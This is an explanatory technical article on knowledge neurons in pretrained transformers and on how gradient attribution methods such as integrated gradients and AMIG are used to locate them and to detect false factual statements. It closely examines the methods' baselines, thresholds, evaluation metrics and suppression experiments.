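# Using fact-storing neurons in pretrained language models to detect incorrect factual statements

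## How language models hold facts and how they can be used to check statements

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. In the process, it picks up many facts. For example, a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is". Knowledge neurons are small units inside the model that, according to some researchers, store such facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) later used these neurons to build a detector of false statements in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. The detector labels a statement true if a chosen set of these neurons is active enough while the model processes it, and false otherwise.

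The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token position with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so that in "The capital of Tanzania is" the last position can receive information from "capital" and "Tanzania". The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

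### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and shrinks the result back to the original length. A neuron is one unit in the longer list, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. BERT-base, the 2018 Google model that Dai and colleagues studied, has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

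Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the layer as a memory. Each neuron has a key, a vector that determines which inputs make it active, and a value, a vector that it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activation. For an input vector x, keys k and values v, and leaving out constant terms:

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

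Here f is a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The more closely the input matches a neuron's key, the more that neuron's value contributes to the output.

A follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), shows how one neuron changes a word's probability. If e is the word's vector in the vocabulary, the neuron adds mᵢ(vᵢ · e) to the word's score. This multiplies the word's probability by exp(mᵢ(vᵢ · e)) before the model rescales all probabilities to sum to 1.

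If a neuron with the key (0.5, 0.75) receives the input x = (1, 2), its activation is the product of the two, 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 2. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "Dodoma", "Nairobi" and "Kampala", each with a starting probability of 33%. If the product of the neuron's value and the word's vector is 0.7 for "Dodoma" and 0 for the other two, the neuron adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the score of "Dodoma". Since exp(1.4) is about 4.06, the probability of "Dodoma" rises to 4.06 / (4.06 + 1 + 1), or 67%. With an activation of 1 it would have risen to 50%, and with 0 it would have stayed at 33%.

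Real neurons are less clear-cut. For the 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Others, mostly in the upper layers, were topics such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, at most about 3.5% of neurons had a value that most favoured the word that came next in the neuron's most activating passage. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the link is real.

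Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. In the 2022 paper, many values favoured a group of related words, such as "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", rather than a single word. These findings are consistent with some kind of memory, but not with one that stores each fact in its own neuron. If facts have a specific location, it is more likely to be a group of neurons, each of which also does other work. The key-value interpretation is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and describes knowledge retrieval as one way to interpret the layer.

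### Triples and cloze queries

To look for facts inside a model, researchers write each one in a standard form, as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma). A template for the relation turns the triple into a cloze query, a sentence with the object left blank, such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly.

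Petroni and colleagues built their dataset, LAMA, from four sources. The largest, T-REx, contributed 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, spread over 41 relations. The rest came from Google-RE (birthplaces, birth dates and places of death), the common-sense collection ConceptNet, and 305 rewritten questions from the reading test SQuAD. The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, compared with 22% for a rule that always guessed the most frequent object of each relation. BERT did much better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on many-to-many relations such as shared borders (24.3%). Petroni and colleagues warned that a correct answer might only reflect words that often occur together. But they also took their scores as a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge, because they used one template per relation and a different wording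 sometimes worked better.

LAMA has faults that matter when building a test of true and false statements from it. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) pointed out in *BEAR* that it allows only single-token answers, which excludes many names, and that its answers are unevenly distributed. For the relation between a place and its continent, "Antarctica" is the right answer 72% of the time. LAMA also lists only one correct answer where several exist. For "Germany shares a border with ___", the listed answer is "Poland", so "Denmark" counts as an error. Swapping in another object from the same relation to make a false statement, as Chen and colleagues did, can therefore accidentally produce a true one.

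In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) extended the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA to 53 languages, creating mLAMA, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used. They translated the templates with Google Translate and took the names from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph. On average, 43% of the triples are available in each language. The multilingual version of BERT did reasonably well in 21 of the languages, but in the other 32 it scored less than 60% of its English score on the same facts. The query language also biased its answers towards particular countries. For example, when asked in Italian where something was created, the model tended to answer Italy. Kassner and colleagues concluded that this model does not store its knowledge independently of language.

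This research uses two families of model that process sentences differently. BERT is an auto-encoding model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens in a text, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. GPT models are auto-regressive, which means they predict each token only from the tokens to its left. When a cloze query has its blank in the middle, BERT can use the words on both sides of the blank, but a GPT model can use only those before it.

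The difference also affects where in a sentence an error can change the model's activations. In "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", the wrong city can influence BERT's neurons at every position. In a GPT model, the activations up to and including "is" are the same as in the true statement, and they can differ only from the city's name onwards. Chen and colleagues tested both families, using the multilingual models m-BERT and m-GPT and the English models BERT and GPT-2.

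### Checking a statement without looking anything up

A cloze query has a model fill in a missing answer, but fact-checking requires judging an answer that someone else has given. Wiland and colleagues partly addressed this by having models score complete sentences. Their example compares sentences naming four candidates for the capital of Uganda by log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each sentence is under the model: −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The correct answer ranks first, but the ranking depends on having other candidates to compare, and one cannot tell from a score of −7.1 alone whether a sentence is true. A sentence can also be improbable merely because its words are rare.

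*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines the task precisely. The input is a single self-contained claim from any source, human or machine. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is true. The method may use the model's parameters and internal activity, but not a search engine, database or retrieved documents.

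Fact-checking systems usually retrieve evidence and have a model compare the claim with it. Vazhentsev and colleagues give several reasons for checking claims against the model's internal knowledge instead. Retrieval can add hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and noisy or irrelevant documents cause false verdicts. A quick internal check could also supply a reward signal during training or run while a model is writing. Chen and colleagues had a similar aim, since fact-checking methods at the time often relied on external data. However, an internal check is limited by what the model learned in training. It can't cover later events, and a falsehood that many sources repeat may look like a fact.

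Predicting whether a model's own answer will be wrong is a different task from checking a given statement, although both use the model's internal activity and are often called "hallucination detection". Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activity at the end of each question, before it began to answer. They averaged the activity separately for questions the model later answered correctly and for those it got wrong, then scored each new question by its position along the line between the two averages. This probe (a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input) was trained on trivia and also worked for questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not for mathematical word problems. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy in predicting correctness from activity at the first token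 of the answer.

A probe applied only to the question cannot check statements. It would give "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" the same score, because it produces the score before either city appears. Predicting a model's errors and checking statements can even require opposite verdicts. If a model would answer "Dodoma", an error predictor should predict no error, while a fact-checker given the sentence about Dar es Salaam should reject it.

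*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether its answer was a hallucination, a plausible but false output. Across six models, these predictions were 70% to 84% accurate on trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions, so the neurons may track a tendency to comply more than the truth of any particular statement. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed the prediction result but not that these specific neurons uniquely encode the behaviour, since the selection method picks representatives from larger groups of neurons that vary together.

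### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector judges 100 true and 100 false statements, with this result:

| | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true statements | 60 | 40 |
| 100 false statements | 20 | 80 |

Precision is the share of statements the detector judges true that are actually true, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true statements judged true, here 60 out of 100, or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.667. The false positive rate is the share of false statements judged true, here 0.2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements judged correctly (0.6) and the share of false statements judged correctly (0.8), here 0.7. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

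Now replace the detector with a rule that answers "true" every time:

| Measure | Example detector | Always "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The F1 scores are identical, although the rule catches no false statements. F1 ignores how many false statements a detector correctly rejects, so on a balanced test a detector that scores below 0.667 does worse than one that labels every statement true.

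F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of true statements in the test set. The always-true rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.667 at a prevalence of 0.5, 0.18 at 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.01. If the example detector is tested on 20 true and 180 false statements, with its recall and false positive rate unchanged, it labels 12 true and 36 false statements as true. Its precision falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.7. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same prevalence.

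Most detectors give each statement a score, which becomes a verdict only after someone sets a threshold. AUROC evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on prevalence, and guessing gives 0.5. Computed from only the verdicts in the first table, AUROC is 0.7, the same as balanced accuracy; the always-true rule gets 0.5 because it ties every pair. A detector in use still needs a threshold, and AUROC does not show where to set it. Swapping which class counts as positive and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but generally changes precision, recall and F1. Chen and colleagues report precision for true statements, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues treat false claims as the positive class.

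### The idea behind the detector

Chen and colleagues locate knowledge neurons with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer. They then average the activations of a selected group of these neurons while the model processes a new statement, and judge the statement true if the average passes a threshold. For this to work, facts must be stored in small groups of neurons that a search can find. Those neurons must also be more active for "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" than for "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", even though the sentences share their subject, their relation and most of their words. And the difference must hold for statements not used in the search. Chen and colleagues find the neurons with some of the queries of each type and test them on the rest, so neurons found using other countries' capitals must separate true from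 false statements about the capital of Tanzania.

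## Locating the neurons for a fact by gradient attribution

To find the neurons behind a fact, Dai and colleagues estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. They call this estimate an attribution score and keep the neurons with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues changed the starting point of the calculation to suit both BERT and GPT models. They use their version, architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients (AMIG), to find the neurons for their detector.

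### Scoring one neuron

When BERT processes the cloze query "The capital of Tanzania is ___", each neuron has an activation a at the position of the blank, the only position that Dai and colleagues examine. If we replace one neuron's activation with another value w and let the model finish its computation, it assigns a probability P(w) to the correct answer, "Dodoma". P(a) is the model's normal probability for "Dodoma", and P(0) is the probability with the neuron switched off.

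A simple estimate of the neuron's contribution is the gradient P′(a), the slope of this function at the actual activation. But the slope can be zero even when the neuron matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient attributes nothing to x, although f would drop to 0 if x were set to 0. Probabilities also flatten as they approach 1. If a model already assigns "Dodoma" a probability of 99%, slightly more activation in one neuron adds almost nothing, even if the model would no longer predict "Dodoma" without that neuron.

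Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, solve this by adding up the slopes along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. The baseline represents the absence of information. For an image it can be a completely black picture. Dai and colleagues apply the method to neurons and use a baseline of zero:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation αa goes from zero to its actual value. In the f(x) example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, the full change in f.

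In practice, a sum over N equal steps replaces the integral:

score ≈ (a / N) × [P′(a/N) + P′(2a/N) + … + P′(a)]

Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of it. They also recommend checking that the scores of everything that changes along the path add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

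If only one neuron moves, this rule makes its score equal to P(a) − P(0), the drop in the model's probability when that neuron alone is switched off. Switching off each neuron in turn would measure this drop directly, without gradients. Gradients are faster because a single computation returns the slopes for many neurons. Dai and colleagues took an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine phrasings. Moving all 36,864 neurons of BERT-base separately, in 20 steps for each phrasing, would require 6.6 million gradient computations, too many to run in that time. The neurons must therefore move in groups, and each neuron's score then also depends on the others in its group.

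The division of credit within a group of neurons is partly a matter of convention. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁ when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and the baseline is zero. A rule from the economics of cost sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". An attribution score is therefore an estimate under one particular rule, and a suppression experiment is still needed to see what happens when a set of neurons is off.

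### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three neurons, A, B and C, and the calculation uses four steps. The table gives invented slopes of the probability of "Dodoma" at each step.

| Neuron | Activation | Slope at ¼ | Slope at ½ | Slope at ¾ | Slope at full activation | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
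| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues set the threshold for each query at 0.2 times the highest score. Here the threshold is 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, so A and B are knowledge neurons and C is not. A plain gradient would have missed A, the most important of the three, because the slope at A's full activation is zero.

Ranking the neurons by activation would have put C first, although it contributes least. A strongly active neuron may simply be active for most sentences. Dai and colleagues used activation ranking as their comparison method, and it selected many of the same neurons for unrelated facts. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 neurons, out of about four each, compared with 0.09 when integrated gradients were used.

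### Keeping the neurons that many phrasings share

A neuron can also score highly because it helps with grammar or responds to a particular word in the query. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues compare different phrasings of the same fact. They assume that the neurons that express the fact stay the same across phrasings, while the others vary.

Dai and colleagues took their phrasings from ParaRel, a dataset of templates written by experts. Its templates for membership, for example, include "X is a member of Y", "X belongs to the organization of Y" and "X is affiliated with Y". They used 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, which gave 253,448 queries for 27,738 facts. They scored the neurons separately for each query and kept only those that passed the threshold in more than a certain share of a fact's queries. For each relation, they started this share at 70% and adjusted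 it by five percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

The procedure selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses for a fact, because the procedure was designed to produce a number in that range. With a different target range, the same scores would have produced larger or smaller sets.

The assumption that different phrasings of a fact share neurons also fails for many facts. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) pooled the neurons they found for all phrasings of a fact and calculated the share that appeared for at least two phrasings. They used three localization methods, including AMIG and the method of Dai and colleagues. The share was below 10% with all three methods for 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. For these facts, the refining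 step discards nearly all the neurons that the scoring step finds. AMIG has no refining step, so some of the neurons it finds for a fact may reflect the wording of a single query.

### AMIG and its word-by-word baseline

Chen and colleagues kept integrated gradients but replaced the zero baseline. They argue that a baseline should contain as little information as possible, and that using zero everywhere ignores the differences between BERT and GPT models. Their method, AMIG, starts from the neuron's activation when one word of the query is missing.

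This approach comes from *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), which introduces a method for measuring the importance of words in a sentence. Ordinary integrated gradients move all the words towards the baseline together, which can create intermediate sentences with a different meaning or none at all. Enguehard's method moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. He tested it on three BERT-type models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In most cases, hiding the words it ranked highest changed the model's output more than hiding those ranked highest by ordinary integrated gradients. The tests did not involve facts or individual neurons, so they support AMIG's baseline only indirectly.

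For a query of m words, AMIG works as follows:

1. Run the query and record the neuron's activation, a.
2. For each word i, replace that word with a special token, run the changed sentence and record the neuron's activation, bᵢ. The token is a mask token for auto-encoding models such as BERT and an end-of-sequence token for auto-regressive models such as GPT.
3. Calculate a score for each word, with P as the probability of the correct answer to the original query: sᵢ = (a − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ P′(bᵢ + α(a − bᵢ)) dα.
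4. Add up the scores for all words, S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ.
5. Divide S by the sum of the S values of all neurons in the same layer.
6. Keep the neurons whose result exceeds a threshold.

As before, a sum over N steps replaces the integral:

sᵢ ≈ ((a − bᵢ) / N) × [P′(bᵢ + (a − bᵢ)/N) + P′(bᵢ + 2(a − bᵢ)/N) + … + P′(a)]

The equations in the original paper in places use one symbol for both the baseline and the changing activation. Their sum also has the factor a where it should have a − bᵢ, and a is correct only when the baseline is zero. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate symbol for the baseline in the integral, as above, but repeats the error in the sum.

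The new baseline can change which neurons the method selects. Suppose that, for the query "The capital of Tanzania is", the activation of neuron A from the example stays at 2 when "The", "of" or "is" is missing, but falls to 1 without "capital" and to 0 without "Tanzania". The three short words contribute nothing, because a − bᵢ is zero. "Tanzania" contributes 0.18, as in the table. The word "capital" contributes less, say 0.03, because the path from 1 to 2 covers only the flatter part of the curve. The total is 0.21.

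Neuron B has an activation of 1 whichever word is missing, so its total is 0. Neuron C drops from 3 to 0 when either "capital" or "Tanzania" is missing, so it receives 0.03 for each word, or 0.06 in total. If all three neurons are in one layer, their totals add up to 0.27, and dividing by this sum gives final scores of 0.78 for A, 0 for B and 0.22 for C. With a threshold of 0.2 times the highest score, or 0.16, AMIG selects A and C, whereas the older method selected A and B.

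The older method compares a neuron's actual activation with a baseline of zero. AMIG also requires the activation to depend on individual words in the query, so it can exclude neurons that are active for almost any sentence. But it can also miss a neuron that responds to several words and stays active when any one of them is missing. Chen and colleagues report that changing the neurons found by AMIG affected the intended fact more selectively than changing those found by the older method, although the advantage varied widely between languages.

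### How neutral the baseline is

The mask token is a reasonable baseline for BERT, which learned to treat it as a gap. Enguehard prefers it to the padding token, which fills unused space in the input. Models do not learn a meaning for padding, so its vector might happen to be close to a real word's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses the mask token, for a model that learned to fill in masked tokens at every position.

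Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared mask and padding tokens as baselines. With a maximum length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding. At a length of 10, closer to that of a cloze query, the output for mask tokens was still 0.48. AMIG departs further from the recommendation because it replaces only one word at a time. For example, replacing "is" in "The capital of Tanzania is ___" leaves everything a model needs to produce "Dodoma".

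GPT models have no mask token. For GPT-2, Enguehard suggests padding, while Chen and colleagues use the end-of-sequence token. Because this token normally marks the end of a text, placing it in the middle of a query may lead the model to disregard the earlier words as well, so that replacing "Tanzania" also removes part of the effect of "capital". The baseline is therefore probably less neutral for GPT models than for BERT. Chen and colleagues' *Cracking Factual Knowledge* also omits the condition that only one word changes, so its formula, taken literally, replaces the entire query with end-of-sequence tokens.

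With ordinary integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Enguehard points out that this no longer holds for a whole sentence when each word has its own baseline. Because AMIG adds up the words, its final scores are useful only for comparing neurons, and a score of 0.2 does not mean that the neuron supplies 20% of the answer's probability.

Even these comparisons are reliable only within a layer, because AMIG divides each neuron's total by its layer's total. A neuron with a total of 0.01 receives a final score of 0.5 if its layer adds up to 0.02, while a neuron with a total of 0.1 receives only 0.1 if its layer adds up to 1. The division can therefore favour neurons in layers that have little influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues found most of the knowledge neurons of m-BERT in the final layers, but those of m-GPT in early, middle and final layers.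 They attribute this difference to how the two architectures process text, but the division by layer may also contribute to it.

The word-by-word baseline is also slow because it needs a separate calculation for each word. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues report that a single search for the neurons took about 20 seconds for GPT-2 and five minutes for LLaMA2-7b or LLaMA3-8b.

### A separate threshold for each language

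Attribution scores for the same fact can differ greatly between languages, so a single fixed threshold might select many neurons in English and none in Chinese. For each language k, AMIG therefore multiplies the highest score by a factor τₖ that the researchers choose:

Tₖ = τₖ × (highest score in language k)

Setting the threshold as a fraction of the highest score already corrects for differences in scale. If every score in Chinese were half the English one, the same neurons would pass with the same factor. A separate factor for each language matters when the scores are distributed differently, for example when one neuron scores so far above the rest that hardly any others reach 20% of its score. Chen and colleagues then treat the neurons that pass in every language as language-independent knowledge neurons.

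### The method needs the correct answer

P(w) is the probability of one particular word, the correct answer, which someone has to supply. A database can supply it for the facts it contains, but for an unverified claim the correct answer is unknown, so neither method can locate the neurons for the fact in question.

If the calculation used the answer from the claim itself, "Dar es Salaam" instead of "Dodoma", it would return the neurons that make "Dar es Salaam" more probable. It would nearly always return at least one, because the threshold is a fraction of the highest score, so the highest-scoring neuron passes whenever its score is positive. Finding such neurons is therefore no evidence that the claim is true.

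A high attribution score also isn't evidence that the model knows the fact. Chen and colleagues note that they can locate neurons even when the model's own answer is wrong, because they supply the right one. But if the model gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.002%, the top neuron may have raised it from only 0.001%. Because AMIG divides by the layer's total, that neuron can score the same as one that raised the probability from 10% to 90%.

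The detector avoids the problem by using neurons that occur often among other facts with the same relation, whose answers are known. This works only if such facts share neurons. Dai and colleagues found that in BERT, two such facts shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons each. The shared neurons are also the least specific. A neuron that contributes to "Dublin" for Ireland and to "Dodoma" for Tanzania may be involved with capitals in general, and so could be just as active when the sentence names the wrong city.

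### The size of the set depends on hand-picked thresholds

Neither method has a natural boundary between knowledge neurons and other neurons. With the scores from the first table, three values of the threshold factor give three different sets:

| Factor | Threshold | Neurons kept | Their average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | A, B, C | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | A, B | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.108 | A | 2 |

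The last column matters for detection because the detector compares an average activation with a second threshold. If that threshold were 1.8, the same sentence would count as true with one or three neurons and as false with two. Changing the factor therefore requires resetting the detector's threshold too.

Dai and colleagues state their factor of 0.2 and how they adjusted the share of phrasings. The AMIG paper does not give the number of steps or the factor for each language, although the code is public in heng840's repository *AMIG*. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper how much of a difference between two languages, such as a larger set of neurons in one, comes from the model and how much from the choice of factors.

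## Suppression experiments and degenerate knowledge neurons

Researchers check attribution scores by changing the activations of the neurons they have located and measuring the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Suppression sets the activations to zero, while amplification raises them, usually to double their normal value.

### Switching neurons off in BERT

Dai and colleagues tried both on facts from 34 relations, changing about four of BERT's 36,864 neurons for each fact. They then repeated the experiment with a similar number of neurons chosen by activation alone. The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

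| Basis for choosing the neurons | Suppression | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes. A 29% drop lowers a probability of 60% to about 43%, which may still be higher than the probability of any other word.

Suppressing so few neurons has a large effect, but this test partly repeats the method used to select them, because it reverses the path that the attribution scores follow. Amplification is a more independent test because it raises the neurons' activations beyond the range that the scores cover. Neither test measured the effect on other facts, so a lower probability for "Dublin" could be part of a general disturbance to the model's predictions.

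In another experiment, Dai and colleagues did measure the effect on other facts. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero, so that the neurons added nothing to the layer's output. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right words.

| Relation erased | Perplexity for that relation | Perplexity for other relations |
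|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The damage from suppressing neurons was mostly confined to the intended relation. The detector also relies on neurons shared by many facts of one relation, but this experiment does not show that these neurons distinguish right answers from wrong ones. BERT predicted facts poorly for two of the relations even before suppression. A perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,450 for each predicted word.

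Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by changing the neurons' value vectors. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. The original answer remained the first choice in just over half the cases. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that it is an oversimplification to claim such neurons store facts.

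*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found the opposite effect in a small test on GPT-2 Small. It applied the attribution method to the model's last layer, and switching off the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Balogh concludes that these neurons steer the prediction, often towards common words such as "the", while the factual information arrives through attention.

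This shows that a high attribution score does not guarantee the expected effect when many neurons are switched off at once. It does not refute the BERT result, because Balogh switched off 20 neurons in one layer, whereas Dai and colleagues switched off about four from across all 12 layers. Balogh also leaves open whether his explanation applies to BERT.

### Comparing the target fact with an unrelated one

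Chen and colleagues built the comparison with other facts into their measure of success. They suppress or amplify the neurons located for a fact, then measure the change in probability for that fact and for a randomly chosen fact of a different type. For each operation, the success rate is a ratio:

SR = average change for the target fact / average change for the unrelated fact

They add the ratios for suppression and amplification to get a final score. The table compares AMIG with the method of Dai and colleagues.

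| Language | Model | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 | 2.31% |
| English | m-GPT | 5.207 | 5.603 | 7.61% |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 | 84.34% |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 5.439 | 7.859 | 44.49% |

AMIG scored higher in all four cases, but by only 0.091 for m-BERT in English. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error, so that difference could be due to chance.

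The score is the sum of two ratios, one for each operation. Neurons that affected every fact equally would have a ratio of 1 for each operation, and so a score of 2. If AMIG's two ratios were similar, its score of 4.035 means that the target fact changed about twice as much as the unrelated one. But the ratios may have differed, since 3.5 and 0.5 would give almost the same total.

A ratio also hides the size of the effect. Here are three invented results for suppression:

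| Neuron set | Drop for the target fact | Drop for the unrelated fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| B | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 2 |

Sets A and B score the same, although B barely affects the fact. B also scores higher than C, which affects the target fact 20 times as much. When the unrelated change is small, a slight difference in it can change the ratio a lot. If the unrelated change for set B were 0.25% instead of 0.5%, its ratio would double to 8. The large gains in Chinese could therefore come from stronger effects on the target facts, weaker effects on unrelated facts, or both. Chen and colleagues report only the final scores, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

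They also excluded facts with extreme changes in probability, on the grounds that the model had not mastered them. This is reasonable, because a probability that rises from 0.001% to 0.02% has grown by 1,900%, and a few such cases could dominate an average. But the first paper does not give the cut-off or the number of facts removed.

Random neurons would have been a useful baseline. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) used the same kind of ratio on Llama-2-7B, with multiple-choice questions, and included random sets of equal size. On 600 questions from mLAMA in six languages, the random neurons had ratios of 2.0 for amplification and 1.0 for suppression, a total of 3.0. An adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method reached 6.7 and 1.8. On 552 questions from school subjects, the adapted method scored 1.0 and 1.0,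 no better than neurons chosen by activation. The model and question format differ from those in the AMIG tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the random neurons' total of 3.0 suggests that a score of about 4 is only modest evidence of precision.

### Neurons that can stand in for one another

Suppressing one knowledge neuron often has little effect. Chen and colleagues propose that models store some facts in more than one set of neurons, and that these sets can replace one another. They call such neurons degenerate knowledge neurons. In their example, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, hardly changes the answer's probability, but suppressing all five lowers it sharply, so the model seems to need at least one of the two sets.

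Their formal definition has two conditions. Let P be the normal probability of the correct answer and P(−S) the probability after suppressing a set of neurons S. A group D of knowledge neurons is degenerate if:

1. P − P(−S) ≤ T_low for every set S that contains some but not all of the neurons in D
2. P − P(−D) > T_high

The first condition requires that the fact survive the loss of any part of the group, and the second requires that it disappear when the whole group is lost. The researchers choose both thresholds, and the first paper does not state their values.

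Finding every such group would take too long. Each of n neurons can be in or out of a group, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups, and the model has to run again for each one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that every group consists of exactly two neurons, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test.

| Knowledge neurons | Possible groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 |
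| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 |

The algorithm saves further time by working in two steps. It first suppresses each neuron alone and keeps those whose suppression lowers the probability by no more than T_low. It then suppresses every pair of the remaining neurons and keeps the pairs whose suppression lowers the probability by more than T_high.

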